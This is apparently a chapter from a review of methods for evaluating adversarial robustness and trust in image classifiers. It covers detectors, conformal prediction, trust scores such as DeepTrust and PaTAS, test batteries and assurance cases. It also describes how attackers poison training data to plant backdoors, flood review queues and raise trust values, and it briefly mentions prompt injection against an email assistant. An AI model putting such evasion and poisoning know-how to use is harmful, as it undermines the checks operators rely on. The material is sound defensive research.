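The search is far too large to run, so the result is mainly useful for checking claims. A detector's robust accuracy is at least 100% minus its rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so its robust accuracy was at least 56% at a Euclidean distance of 4. That implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. Similarly, the 75% robust accuracy claimed for another detector at distance 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% at distance 1.45, but the best known had 30%.

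Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims made for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. Most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks. The theorem doesn't prove these claims false, because unlimited computing might make robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts this, since the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of training data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. An assessor who sees such a claim should therefore expect a better attack to break the detector.

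The check requires the size of the attack (its budget) as well as the error rates. *Fidelity* (Yang, 2019) reports a detector that caught 97.7% of attacks with 1.67% false alarms. Assuming a 5% ordinary error rate, those figures would imply a robust accuracy of about 91%. If the attacks were on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this would mean a classifier could reach 91% robust accuracy at half that budget, 4/255, where the best classifier in 2021 reached about 79%. The same rates would be far less surprising with a much smaller budget.

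This check doesn't work for the rankings that Kalita and Singh report, because the rankings have no fixed threshold for raising an alarm. The proof also doesn't cover stickers when their size is measured by the number of adjacent pixels they change, because step 3 fails for that measure.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, say 90%. The operator takes labelled pictures that the model has not trained on, records the score the model gives each picture's correct class, and sets a threshold that about 90% of those scores reach. For a new picture, the set contains every class whose score reaches the threshold. The guarantee holds for any model, provided the new picture comes from the same source as the labelled ones.

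An attacker breaks that condition. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, show that coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, falls drastically even under imperceptible changes to the input. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with a 2022 fix that used random noise. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) instead uses networks with limited sensitivity to input changes. Both approaches bound how far an attack can move a class's score and enlarge the prediction set to allow for that movement.

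Zargarbashi and colleagues run the model on a single noisy copy of each picture, whereas earlier methods based on noise needed many runs. They take the bound that randomised smoothing puts on a class's share of the vote and apply it to the coverage itself. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a Euclidean budget of 0.25, the operator has to aim for 96.3% coverage on unattacked pictures to keep 90% under attack. For a budget of 1, the target is 99.95%, and setting it takes at least about 1,900 labelled pictures. The prediction sets were about as large as those from a leading method that needs at least 70 to 110 runs per picture.

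The attacker may know the model and the method, but not the noise. Coverage can fail if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it, so the operator should draw new noise after each picture arrives.

The guarantee also holds only on average across pictures. With 90% coverage on 1,000 pictures, about 100 sets may miss the right answer. If 400 of the sets contain a single class and the operator acts only on those, all 100 misses could be among them, and 25% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

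*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a similar guarantee to decide whether to accept or reject an answer. The guarantee limits how often the system accepts a picture whose answer an attack has changed. On ImageNet, with a limit of 5% and a Euclidean budget of 0.14, a check that takes one model run accepted 56.11% of pictures. Full randomised smoothing certified 70.06% but needed 1,950 runs for each certificate. Both methods also need 50 runs to choose the answer. The attacker has full access to the model but again does not know the noise.

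The 5% is a share of all pictures, so up to 8.9% of the accepted ones could have changed answers. The operator can also run the full certificate whenever the quick check rejects a picture. This combined procedure accepted 72.35% of pictures and took 829 runs per picture on average. An attacker who makes the quick check reject every picture would raise that average to about 2,000 runs.

### What abstaining costs

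An attacker may want the model's predictions to be rejected. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes prediction sets as large as possible. In a ten-class task, a set with all ten classes always contains the right answer, but someone still has to look at the image to identify it.

Suppose the marketplace filter receives 10,000 pictures a day and would misclassify 500 of them. A check sends 600 of the pictures to human reviewers, including 300 of the 500 errors. The reviewers can handle 1,000 a day. Then an attacker uploads 5,000 harmless pictures, altered to trigger the check. The check sends 4,000 of them to the reviewers, and the filter classifies the other 1,000 correctly.

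| | Ordinary day | Day of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures received | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Accepted automatically | 9,400 | 10,400 |
| Errors among those accepted | 200 | 200 |
| Accuracy on accepted pictures | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Sent to reviewers | 600 | 4,600 |
| Left unreviewed that day | 0 | 3,600 |

The service has become worse, even though accuracy on accepted pictures has gone up. If the reviewers take pictures from the queue at random, they reach only about 65 of its 300 errors. If the marketplace then uses the filter's answer for the unreviewed pictures, the day ends with about 435 errors instead of 200. If it holds those pictures back, about 470 honest uploads have to wait.

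A review is worth its cost if the chance of an error is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. At $0.50 per review and $20 per error, that threshold is 2.5%. On the ordinary day, the marketplace spends $300 on reviews and avoids $6,000 in errors. Clearing the queue on the day of the attack would cost $2,300, including $2,000 to review pictures that the attacker never needed to get past the filter.

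The marketplace could limit how many reviews each account can trigger, but an attacker with enough accounts can get around that. The marketplace could also make the check less strict, which would shorten the queue but let more errors through.

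## Computing a degree of trust from data, parameters and confidence

The checks in the previous section identify predictions that a person should review. Researchers have also tried to compute a trust value for a whole network or for each of its answers. Some use the network's confidence on labelled pictures, while others use counts of successes and failures or opinions about the training data. These values all depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the formula itself, and an attacker who knows the formula may be able to raise the result.

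### Rewarding well-placed confidence

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, start from two assumptions about people. We trust someone less if they are very confident in a wrong answer, and also if they are hesitant about a right one. For a network that answers with confidence $C$, they define

$$Q = \begin{cases} C^{\alpha} & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ (1-C)^{\beta} & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

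In the tests, both exponents are 1, so a right answer with 90% confidence scores 0.9 and a wrong one scores 0.1. The average scores for each class form a "trust spectrum", and the average over all classes is a single score for the network, NetTrustScore. If every picture counts equally, NetTrustScore is the accuracy times the mean confidence of right answers, plus the error rate times (1 − the mean confidence of wrong answers).

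Wong and colleagues scored four well-known networks on 2,500 ImageNet pictures.

| Network | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

ResNet-50 was 6.9 points more accurate than MobileNet-V2, but its trust score was only 3.7 points higher, partly because it was more confident when wrong. The scores for individual classes are probably more useful than the overall score. All four networks scored badly on "screen" and "monitor", so a developer would know to examine those classes.

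However, the formula rewards a network for exaggerating its confidence whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose a network has a 70% chance of being right about a picture. If it reports a confidence of 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it reports complete certainty, its expected score is 0.70. Wong and colleagues suggest a larger $\beta$ for medical uses, to penalise overconfidence more, but complete certainty would still give the highest expected score.

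The NetTrustScore tests did not include attacked pictures. Projected gradient descent would push the score towards zero, because it raises the confidence in wrong answers. But an attacker who wanted to hide the damage could aim for wrong answers with low confidence instead. A ten-class network that got every picture wrong with a confidence of 0.2 would have a NetTrustScore of 0.8, higher than any network in the table. An operator also cannot compute the score for a new picture, because the calculation requires the right answer.

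### Opinions with a separate uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 can mean very different things. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, contrasts a fair coin, where we know that heads and tails are equally likely, with life on a planet in some distant solar system, where we may have no idea. Subjective logic keeps these cases apart. A subjective opinion about a statement consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which sum to one. It also has a base rate $a$, the probability one would give the statement without any evidence. The projected probability, or projected trust, combines them into one number:

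$$P = b + a\,u.$$

If an assessor has $r$ observations in favour of the statement and $s$ against it, the usual conversion is

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

With a base rate of 0.5, this gives the same estimate as assuming beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the statement "the model will withstand the next attack", the results look like this:

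| Attacks resisted | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None tried | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

The uncertainty depends only on how many attacks the tester ran. It is 0.02 after any 100 attacks, however weak they were.

Fusion combines several opinions about the same statement. Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence, which suits independent sources. Averaging fusion takes the mean of the evidence, which suits sources that observed the same thing. If two teams run the same 100 attacks on a model and both find that it resists 90, cumulative fusion counts 180 resisted attacks out of 200 and halves the uncertainty, although the second team has added almost no evidence. Averaging fusion leaves the opinion unchanged. Attacks that exploit the same weakness aren't independent either,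 so adding up their results also overstates the evidence.

### Discounting a test

Discounting is for opinions from a source that one does not fully trust. If the assessor's trust in the source is $P$, the source's opinion becomes

$$(b, d, u) \;\to\; \big(Pb,\; Pd,\; 1 - P(b+d)\big).$$

Suppose that the 100 attacks above were a static test, which deserves discounting because real attackers adapt. The assessor decides to give it a trust of 0.3 as a guide to what an informed attacker would achieve. Belief falls from 0.882 to 0.265, disbelief falls from 0.098 to 0.029, and uncertainty rises to 0.706. The projected trust is

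$$0.265 + 0.5 \times 0.706 = 0.618.$$

More than half of this 0.62 comes from the base rate, which the assessor chose before seeing any result. A base rate of 0.1 would give a projected trust of 0.34, and a base rate of 0.9 would give 0.90. Before discounting, the same change in the base rate would have raised the projected trust only from 0.88 to 0.90.

A fully trusted test in which the model resisted 62 of 100 attacks would also give a projected trust of 0.618. We would then know that the model fails quite often, whereas after discounting we know very little. An assessor should therefore report the whole opinion and the base rate along with the projected trust.

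Discounting also can't turn a poor test into evidence against the model. As trust in the test falls to zero, the projected trust moves to the base rate. If adaptive attacks have usually broken similar models, as they did the twelve language-model defences tested by Nasr and colleagues, the assessor should set the base rate below 0.5 to reflect that record.

Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, object that discounting has no natural meaning in terms of evidence. Converting the discounted opinion back into counts gives 0.75 resisted attacks and 0.08 successful ones, which is less than one result in total, down from a hundred. They propose reducing the evidence itself instead. Multiplying the counts by 0.3 leaves 27 resisted attacks and 3 successful ones, for a projected trust of 0.875.

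Which of these is right depends on why the assessor doubts the test. If some of the records may be unusable, scaling down the evidence makes sense, and a longer test should then raise trust. If the assessor doubts that results from static attacks apply to an informed attacker, a longer static test should hardly raise trust. The ordinary rule fits this second case: resisting 9,000 of 10,000 attacks still gives 0.62, while scaling the evidence by 0.3 gives 0.90. The ordinary rule is therefore the better choice for static tests.

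But a developer could exploit this discounting by submitting the same 100 results as ten reports, each showing 9 of 10 attacks resisted. If the assessor discounts each report to 0.3 and then fuses them by adding up the evidence, the projected trust rises from 0.62 to 0.81 with no new attacks tested. Škorić and colleagues point out that the order of discounting and fusion affects the result under the ordinary rule, but not under their own. Assessors using the ordinary rule should first fuse all the results that share the same reason for doubt, and then discount them once.

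In *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues also criticise the foundations of subjective logic, including the fusion rule and the link between opinions and probability distributions. Their criticisms don't affect the 0.89 for the undiscounted test, because ordinary Bayesian statistics gives the same figure.

### DeepTrust

Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020), in *There Is Hope After All*, applied subjective logic inside a neural network. Their method, DeepTrust, starts from an opinion about the training data and repeats the network's arithmetic with opinions in place of numbers. Where the network multiplies an input by a weight, DeepTrust multiplies the opinions about them to get an opinion on whether both are trustworthy. The projected trust of the result is the product of the two projected trusts. Where the network adds up its weighted inputs,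 DeepTrust combines the opinions about them using averaging fusion.

DeepTrust starts with complete uncertainty about the weights. During training, an output close to the right label counts as evidence for the network, and any other output counts as evidence against it. DeepTrust multiplies the resulting opinion by the opinion about the labels and uses the product to update its opinions about the weights. The opinion about the network is the average of the opinions about its output neurons.

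Cheng and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, after altering some of the training labels. They gave the altered examples an opinion of complete uncertainty. Both networks in the table had 1,000 hidden neurons, in either one layer or two.

| Labels altered | Accuracy, one layer | Trust, one layer | Accuracy, two layers | Trust, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
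| 0% | 90.29% | 78.46% | 91.03% | 67.54% |
| 10% | 81.18% | 60.74% | 80.74% | 44.71% |
| 20% | 71.77% | 50.00% | 73.53% | 30.34% |
| 50% | 52.60% | 49.99% | 53.15% | 25.10% |
| 100% | 36.10% | 49.99% | 37.19% | 25.10% |

They conclude that the network with one hidden layer is more trustworthy than the one with two, even when the data are bad. That is hard to accept, because the two networks were about equally accurate throughout. Trust in the one-layer network also stayed at 50% while its accuracy halved, so someone who had corrupted a fifth of the labels could have corrupted all the others without lowering the score. Trust in the two-layer network settled at 25%. This suggests that the lowest value depends on how many uncertain opinions DeepTrust multiplies together, and has little to do with the data.

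In another test, DeepTrust gave a trust of 0.21 to one network's prediction that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US presidential election, and 0.5 to another network's prediction that Donald Trump would win. Cheng and colleagues used the actual election results to count the networks' errors, so nobody could have obtained these values before the vote.

*PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) argues that DeepTrust combines incompatible operators. Fusion is for several sources' opinions about one statement, while multiplication is for opinions about different statements. DeepTrust fuses products that each concern a different input and weight, so they are not opinions about the same statement. *PaTAS* also says it is unclear how DeepTrust would work in deeper networks. This second criticism is less convincing, since the DeepTrust paper gives formulas for two layers and results for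 up to five hidden layers.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthiness Evaluation and Trust-Aware Design of CNN Architectures*, point out another fault in DeepTrust: it gives every weight the same opinion. Their successor method for image networks corrects this by treating a small gradient as evidence for a weight and a large one as evidence against it. The method can also rate images by their gradients. Clean CIFAR-10 images had an average trust of 0.66, compared with 0.48 to 0.51 for images altered by five standard attacks.

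The paper does not claim that this can identify attacks, and the averages don't show how much the two groups overlap. The attacks were also designed without regard to the score. If the threshold for a small gradient is fixed, gradient masking could make pictures look more trustworthy, because it can make gradients vanish.

DeepTrust's main assumption is that someone can supply an accurate opinion about the data. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this information is often missing, and suggest assuming complete uncertainty in those cases.

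### PaTAS, a trust calculation beside the network

PaTAS, short for Parallel Trust Assessment System, also runs a second calculation alongside the network, but it uses discounting where DeepTrust uses multiplication. Every neuron has a trust node. If the neuron's inputs have opinions $T_{x_i}$ and its weights have opinions $T_{\theta_i}$, the trust node computes

$$T_z = \bigoplus_i \big(T_{\theta_i} \otimes T_{x_i}\big),$$

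where $\otimes$ is discounting and $\oplus$ is averaging fusion. The weight plays the part of a source reporting on its input. Each opinion is about whether a quantity rests on reliable evidence, so a trust of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the prediction is right.

Take a neuron with two fully trusted inputs, and suppose that the trust in its weights is 0.9 and 0.4. Discounting gives the opinions $(0.9, 0, 0.1)$ and $(0.4, 0, 0.6)$. Averaging fusion gives more influence to the less uncertain one:

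$$b = \frac{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1}{0.1 + 0.6} = 0.83.$$

The belief does not depend on the sizes of the weights. Even if the first weight were almost zero, so that the neuron's output depended almost entirely on the poorly trusted one, the belief would still be 0.83. Ouattara and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

PaTAS learns its opinions about the weights during training. After each batch of examples, it does the following for every neuron:

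1. It counts the incoming weights whose gradients are below a threshold $\varepsilon$ as evidence for the neuron, and the others as evidence against it.
2. It weakens this evidence if the batch's labels are uncertain or distrusted.
3. It averages the result into each weight's existing opinion.
4. It multiplies that opinion by a combined opinion about the input and the labels, which takes the lower of their two beliefs and the higher of their two disbeliefs.

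PaTAS treats a weight's value as unsupported by the data if trusted labels keep causing large corrections to it after the rest of the network has settled. For a new picture, it then computes an opinion using only the neurons the picture activates.

### Results that follow from the stated opinions

The first test used 569 samples of breast tissue, labelled benign or malignant, and a network with 16 hidden neurons. Ouattara and colleagues corrupted the measurements or the labels and gave PaTAS matching opinions about them. In the table, trust is the belief that PaTAS assigns to the output when the input is fully trusted.

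| Measurements | Labels | Trust, ε = 0.1 | Trust, ε = 0.01 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Trusted | 0.88 | 0.62 | 98% | 97% |
| Uncertain | Trusted | 0.32 | 0.15 | 96% | 96% |
| Trusted | Uncertain | 0.29 | 0.12 | 69% | 94% |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0.28 | 0.17 | 66% | 85% |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 66% | 85% |
| Any | Distrusted | 0 | 0 | 96–98% | 3–4% |

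When the researchers swapped every label and marked them all as distrusted, training accuracy was excellent but trust was zero. The test accuracy shows that zero trust was correct, but that result came from how the researchers had marked the labels, not from anything PaTAS detected. When PaTAS multiplies two opinions, their disbeliefs combine as $d_1 + d_2 - d_1 d_2$, which equals 1 whenever either of them is 1.

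If the researchers had marked the swapped labels as trusted, trust would presumably have been about 0.88. With two classes, swapping every label just exchanges the names "benign" and "malignant". The network would learn the task as easily as before, with equally small gradients, and PaTAS would have given that score to a network that misclassifies at least 96% of the test samples.

The data has the same damage in both rows with 66% training accuracy. Changing only the stated opinion, from complete uncertainty to $(0.25, 0.25, 0.5)$, reduced trust from 0.28 to 0.11. Trust also depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$, so Ouattara and colleagues advise comparing a network with a healthy reference run instead of interpreting its trust value on its own.

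### A backdoor in handwritten digits

The researchers then planted a backdoor in a digit-recognition network by poisoning a third of the MNIST training pictures. They added a small patch in one corner and changed the labels of the digits 6 and 9, then marked the patch and the changed labels as distrusted. With a four-by-four-pixel patch, trust was 0.90 for the digit 3, which they had not relabelled, and 0.58 for the digit 6. When they trained the network ten times and followed the neurons that each picture activated, trust averaged 0.884 for the 3 and 0.503 for the 6.

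Clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the network classified 97.6% of clean sixes correctly but only 1% of patched ones. The low trust is therefore a useful warning about the digit 6, but an operator can't use it to identify which pictures contain the trigger. Clean and patched sixes had the same trust, 0.503, unless the researchers configured PaTAS to distrust the patch.

They also tried a conformity score, which compares each pixel with its normal range in the training data and needs no knowledge of the trigger. It separated patched from clean pictures perfectly because the patch covered border pixels that almost never vary. When they fitted the score to the poisoned training data, it ranked a clean picture above a patched one only 73% of the time for one digit and 67% for the other. With the estimated input opinions, trust still differed between 3 and 6, at 0.78 against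 0.50. But the opinions about the weights apparently still came from training in which they had marked the bad labels.

Another experiment looks more promising because it needs no test data. Trust in a digit-recognition network was 0.998 when its training labels were correct, and 0.68 whether 10%, 30% or 50% of them were wrong. With 10% wrong, test accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 94.7%, so the drop in trust was a much clearer sign of the wrong labels.

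However, PaTAS treated the labels as uncertain in the corrupted runs and may have treated them as trusted in the clean run. The clean run has exactly the same trust in a second series, where PaTAS certainly treated the labels as trusted. If it did so here too, some or all of the drop could come from the stated opinion about the labels rather than from the corruption. The nearly constant 0.68 would fit that explanation, although Ouattara and colleagues attribute that value to almost every batch containing some wrong labels.

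### Comparison with other detectors

To test PaTAS on single predictions, Ouattara and colleagues combined its trust value with the network's confidence and compared this score with simpler ones on unfamiliar and corrupted pictures. The table shows the chance that a normal picture scores higher than an abnormal one.

| Score | Clothes shown to a digit network | Corrupted digits | Digits shown to a clothing network |
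|---|---|---|---|
| PaTAS | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.781 |
| PaTAS without input opinions | 0.896 | 0.639 | Not tested |
| Conformity alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.481 |
| Mahalanobis distance of hidden features | 0.978 | 0.743 | 0.988 |
| Confidence | 0.883 | 0.631 | 0.805 |

According to the paper, conformity accounts for most of PaTAS's performance. On the digit network, conformity alone beat the full PaTAS score, and PaTAS without it was hardly better than confidence. Conformity failed when the researchers showed digits to a clothing network, because the digits' pixel values fall within the normal range for clothes. With a convolutional clothing network, PaTAS scored 0.201 on that task, which means it usually gave digits higher trust scores than clothes.

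PaTAS would not much help the road-sign classifier from earlier sections. On a dataset of real road signs, it separated clean from corrupted pictures with a score of only 0.545. Each pixel's value varies so much between photographs that few values look unusual.

The networks were also small. Most had a single hidden layer of at most 512 neurons, although the revised paper adds convolutional networks, including one with seven residual layers and 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The method does not yet cover transformers, so it cannot be used on today's language models. Updating the trust values during training slowed it from about 2,200 steps a second to about seven, but a developer can do the updates afterwards from a record of the training.

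### Could an attacker raise the trust value?

PaTAS has a narrow threat model. The attacker may corrupt a limited share of the training data but cannot influence the defender's opinions about data of known origin. Even against this attacker, Ouattara and colleagues prove only that the calculation behaves consistently. They give no limit on how far a given amount of poisoned data could distort the trust value. The threat model does not cover attacks that alter the input of a finished model, such as projected gradient descent.

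The formulas suggest that such attacks would work well. The conformity score ignores any deviation of up to one standard deviation from a pixel's training average. In greyscale CIFAR-10 images, a typical standard deviation is 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255, or about 0.03, is roughly a seventh of that, so it would have little or no effect on the score for most pixels.

The rest of the trust value depends on which neurons the picture activates. If an attacker alters a 6 so that the backdoored network reads it as a 3, the picture will probably activate neurons that PaTAS trusts more, and the wrong answer could get a higher trust value than the right one. The attacker could also search for an alteration that raises the trust value, as Carlini and Wagner searched for alterations that evaded detectors.

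PaTAS gives more trust to a network's weights when the gradients are small. A conspicuous trigger is easy for a network to learn, so its gradients soon become small. Someone who poisons the training data therefore mainly has to keep the bad labels from arousing suspicion. An assessor who receives a PaTAS value should ask who supplied the opinions about the labels and what evidence they had.

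## Combining the evidence into a decision on use

An assessment may produce a robust accuracy, some certificates, a contest report and perhaps a trust value. Each covers a different attacker or a different part of the system, so none is enough on its own to decide whether to use the model. Assessors combine them in two main ways. A test battery runs many attacks and summarizes the results. An assurance case is a structured argument in which each piece of evidence must support a particular claim about a stated use.

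### Test batteries

*Auto-ART*, an open-source framework from April 2026, contains more than 50 attacks and runs quick checks before the expensive ones. Its screening measure uses the network's hidden features. If $d_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between the centres of two classes and $d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance of a picture from its own class's centre, the measure is

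$$\frac{d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{within}}}{d_{\text{between}}},$$

with negative values set to zero. A high value means that the classes are well separated. The measure takes about 12 seconds per model on a graphics processor, compared with about 360 for AutoAttack.

The validation used ten CIFAR-10 models from the public ranking. The screening measure and AutoAttack agreed on the order of 42 of the 45 pairs, and the models in each of the other three pairs were within about half a point of each other. This agreement is good, but all ten models had been built to resist attack. An ordinary network may separate clean images well and still have 0% robust accuracy, and the result doesn't show that screening would detect such a network.

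The check for gradient masking is less convincing. It raises an alarm if at least two of three signals are present: a large average gradient, a big difference between white-box and black-box results, and a gradient that changes a lot under slight noise. A masked network whose gradients have vanished would not trigger the first signal. The framework detected masking in 92% of 12 settings known to cause it, but its developer had chosen the gradient threshold using those same settings, so the rate on new ones may well be lower.

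The battery then attacks each model under several norms. Across the ten models, accuracy under the worst norm averaged 23.5 points lower than under the usual largest-change norm. Accuracy averaged over all norms was 12.3 points lower, so the gap between the average and the worst case was 11.2 points. The abstract gives this gap as 23.5 points, but the results do not support that. These gaps depend on the budget chosen for each norm. All four models shown in detail were least accurate under the norm that adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, a weakness that none of the usual CIFAR-10 rankings would have revealed.

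### What a weighted score hides

*Auto-ART* also condenses its results into one security score:

$$S = 0.4 \times \text{clean accuracy} + 0.4 \times (1 - \text{average attack success}) + 0.2 \times \text{certified accuracy}.$$

Suppose a tester uses it to compare two road-sign classifiers under five kinds of attack, one of which is stickers.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 88% |
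| Success of each of the other four attacks | 5% | 35% |
| Success of stickers | 100% | 35% |
| Certified accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Security score | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Classifier A has the better score, although anyone with the right stickers can fool it every time. Raising the stickers' success rate from 0% to 100% lowers a classifier's score by only 0.08, as much as losing 20 points of clean accuracy does. The tester can also raise A's score to 0.83 by adding 45 weak attacks that each succeed 5% of the time, even though the stickers still always work.

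Changing the weights would not solve this, because the score averages over attacks, while the attacker chooses which one to use. Mattioli and colleagues also object that a weighted sum treats the attributes as independent when they often interact. They suggest the Choquet integral, which extends the weighted sum and can also weight combinations of attributes. In its strictest form, it equals the lowest score, so a high score on one attribute cannot make up for a low score on another.

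*AI-Compass* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a battery of tests for robustness, how well people can interpret a model's decisions, and the role of individual neurons. It summarises the results on a radar chart, which keeps the scores separate by giving each its own spoke. But if robustness has only one spoke, that score may itself be an average that hides a poor result against sticker attacks.

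A safer procedure is to set a pass mark for each attack that matters and reject any model that misses one. A composite score can then help to choose among the models that passed. *Auto-ART* also sets pass marks, for example by requiring that two kinds of attack on agents succeed no more than 5% of the time.

### Assurance cases

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adapts assurance cases to machine learning. Safety engineers have long used such cases, and British regulation requires them for nuclear energy.

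The argument starts from a top claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe". That is too vague to test, so the developer replaces it with the claim that the system meets a list of requirements. The developer must justify this step with a side-claim, which gives a reason to believe that a system meeting the list would be safe enough. The developer then divides the requirements among the system's components until each sub-claim is narrow enough for a test or proof to support it directly.

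Engineers find the requirements by asking what would happen if each signal in the system were missing, late or wrong. In one case study, an underwater robot inspects pipelines. If it misclassifies a pipeline, its path planner receives a wrong value, and the robot may come too close to the pipeline. A fault tree then shows which component failures, alone or together, lead to an accident, and how likely each can be without making the total risk intolerable.

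Fault trees can understate risk when there is an attacker. Suppose a car fails to stop only if its camera misses a stop sign and its map also lacks that sign. If the camera misses 6% of signs and the map lacks 1%, independently, both fail for 0.06% of signs. An attacker who can make the camera miss any sign raises this to 1%. An attacker who also knows which signs the map lacks can target one of those, so that both safeguards fail.

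A case improves on a composite score because classifier A's high clean accuracy could not offset its failure with stickers. The claim about stickers would have no support, and any reader could see the gap. But if nobody thought of a requirement, it would be missing from the case without leaving a visible gap. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their own case are undeveloped, and that a team with too little experience or data may do the analysis badly.

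### Reliability under an expected mix of inputs

Robustness results concern small regions around test inputs, while a safety requirement usually limits how often the whole system fails. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, connect the two. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and estimate the chance that the next input is misclassified as

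$$\lambda = \sum_i p_i \lambda_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. The list of all the $p_i$ is called the operational profile.

The method has four steps:

1. Make the cells smaller than the distance between inputs of different classes, so that each cell has one right answer.
2. Estimate the operational profile from data that represent actual use.
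3. Sample random points in each cell and count the model's errors.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on a toy problem with two classes of points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The average cell had an error rate of 0.30%, but the weighted estimate was 0.49% because errors were concentrated in an area where inputs were also common. For a network that reads handwritten digits, weighting lowered the estimate from 10.7% to 3.7%, compared with an ordinary test error of 2.35%. For CIFAR-10 photographs, weighting lowered it only from 23.8% to 23.4%, compared with a test error of 8.5%. Photographs have far too many cells to check, so for both the digits and the photographs the team examined only the most common cells in a compressed description of the data.

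These estimates rest on the strong assumptions that the data represent actual use, that inputs within a cell are evenly spread, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the last is hard to justify. The stated precision also needs checking. For the toy problem, they report a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, hardly above the estimate itself, but their formula and printed variance give about 0.9%, so one of the printed figures must be wrong.

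The approach can still change a decision. Dong and colleagues used it on a small wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered the detector's average precision from 0.98 to 0.81, a drop large enough that the training may have made the robot less reliable under its expected mix of inputs. The ordinary network could then be the better choice for a robot that nobody attacks.

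### When an attacker changes the mix

The operational profile describes inputs that nobody has chosen to cause an error. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) objects that attackers' inputs don't fit this description, because attackers send unusual inputs and, once they find a mistake, can repeat it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) adds that predicting how attackers will change the mix of inputs is difficult, if not impossible.

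Take a road-sign classifier with the following invented profile.

| Kind of input | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 90% | 3% | 2.70 points |
| Rain or glare | 9.9% | 33% | 3.27 points |
| Stickers or graffiti | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06 points |

The total error rate is about 6.0%, and stickers account for a hundredth of those errors. If vandals increase the share of stickered signs tenfold, the total rises only to about 6.5%. But if someone puts stickers on every sign along one road, the classifier misreads 60% of the signs there. The average error rate is therefore the wrong measure for people who drive on that road, even after the frequencies are corrected.

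The attacker also changes the rate within each cell. The 60% applies to stickers placed without a plan, and an attacker who searches for the best position may succeed much more often.

In another paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao and colleagues argue that testers waste effort on adversarial inputs that would hardly ever occur in use. Ignoring such inputs is good advice for reducing accidents, but it could be harmful against an attacker, because an attacker who controls the input can submit a rare one as easily as a common one.

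Whether there is such an attacker depends on how and where the model is used. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that what matters is how likely an attack is where the model operates, and that a developer can lower this likelihood by restricting access. This argument is correct but incomplete. It supports using $\lambda$ for a camera in a locked factory hall. For a system that strangers can reach, the assessor should report $\lambda$ for ordinary use and the result of the strongest attack separately. Dong and colleagues propose monitoring the mix of inputs during operation and updating the case when it changes. This can reveal an attack, but only after it has begun.

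### Limiting what the model can do

An operator can sometimes trust a system more than the model inside it. If the email assistant has no way to send mail to an unapproved address, a prompt injection cannot make it do so, however easily the model is fooled.

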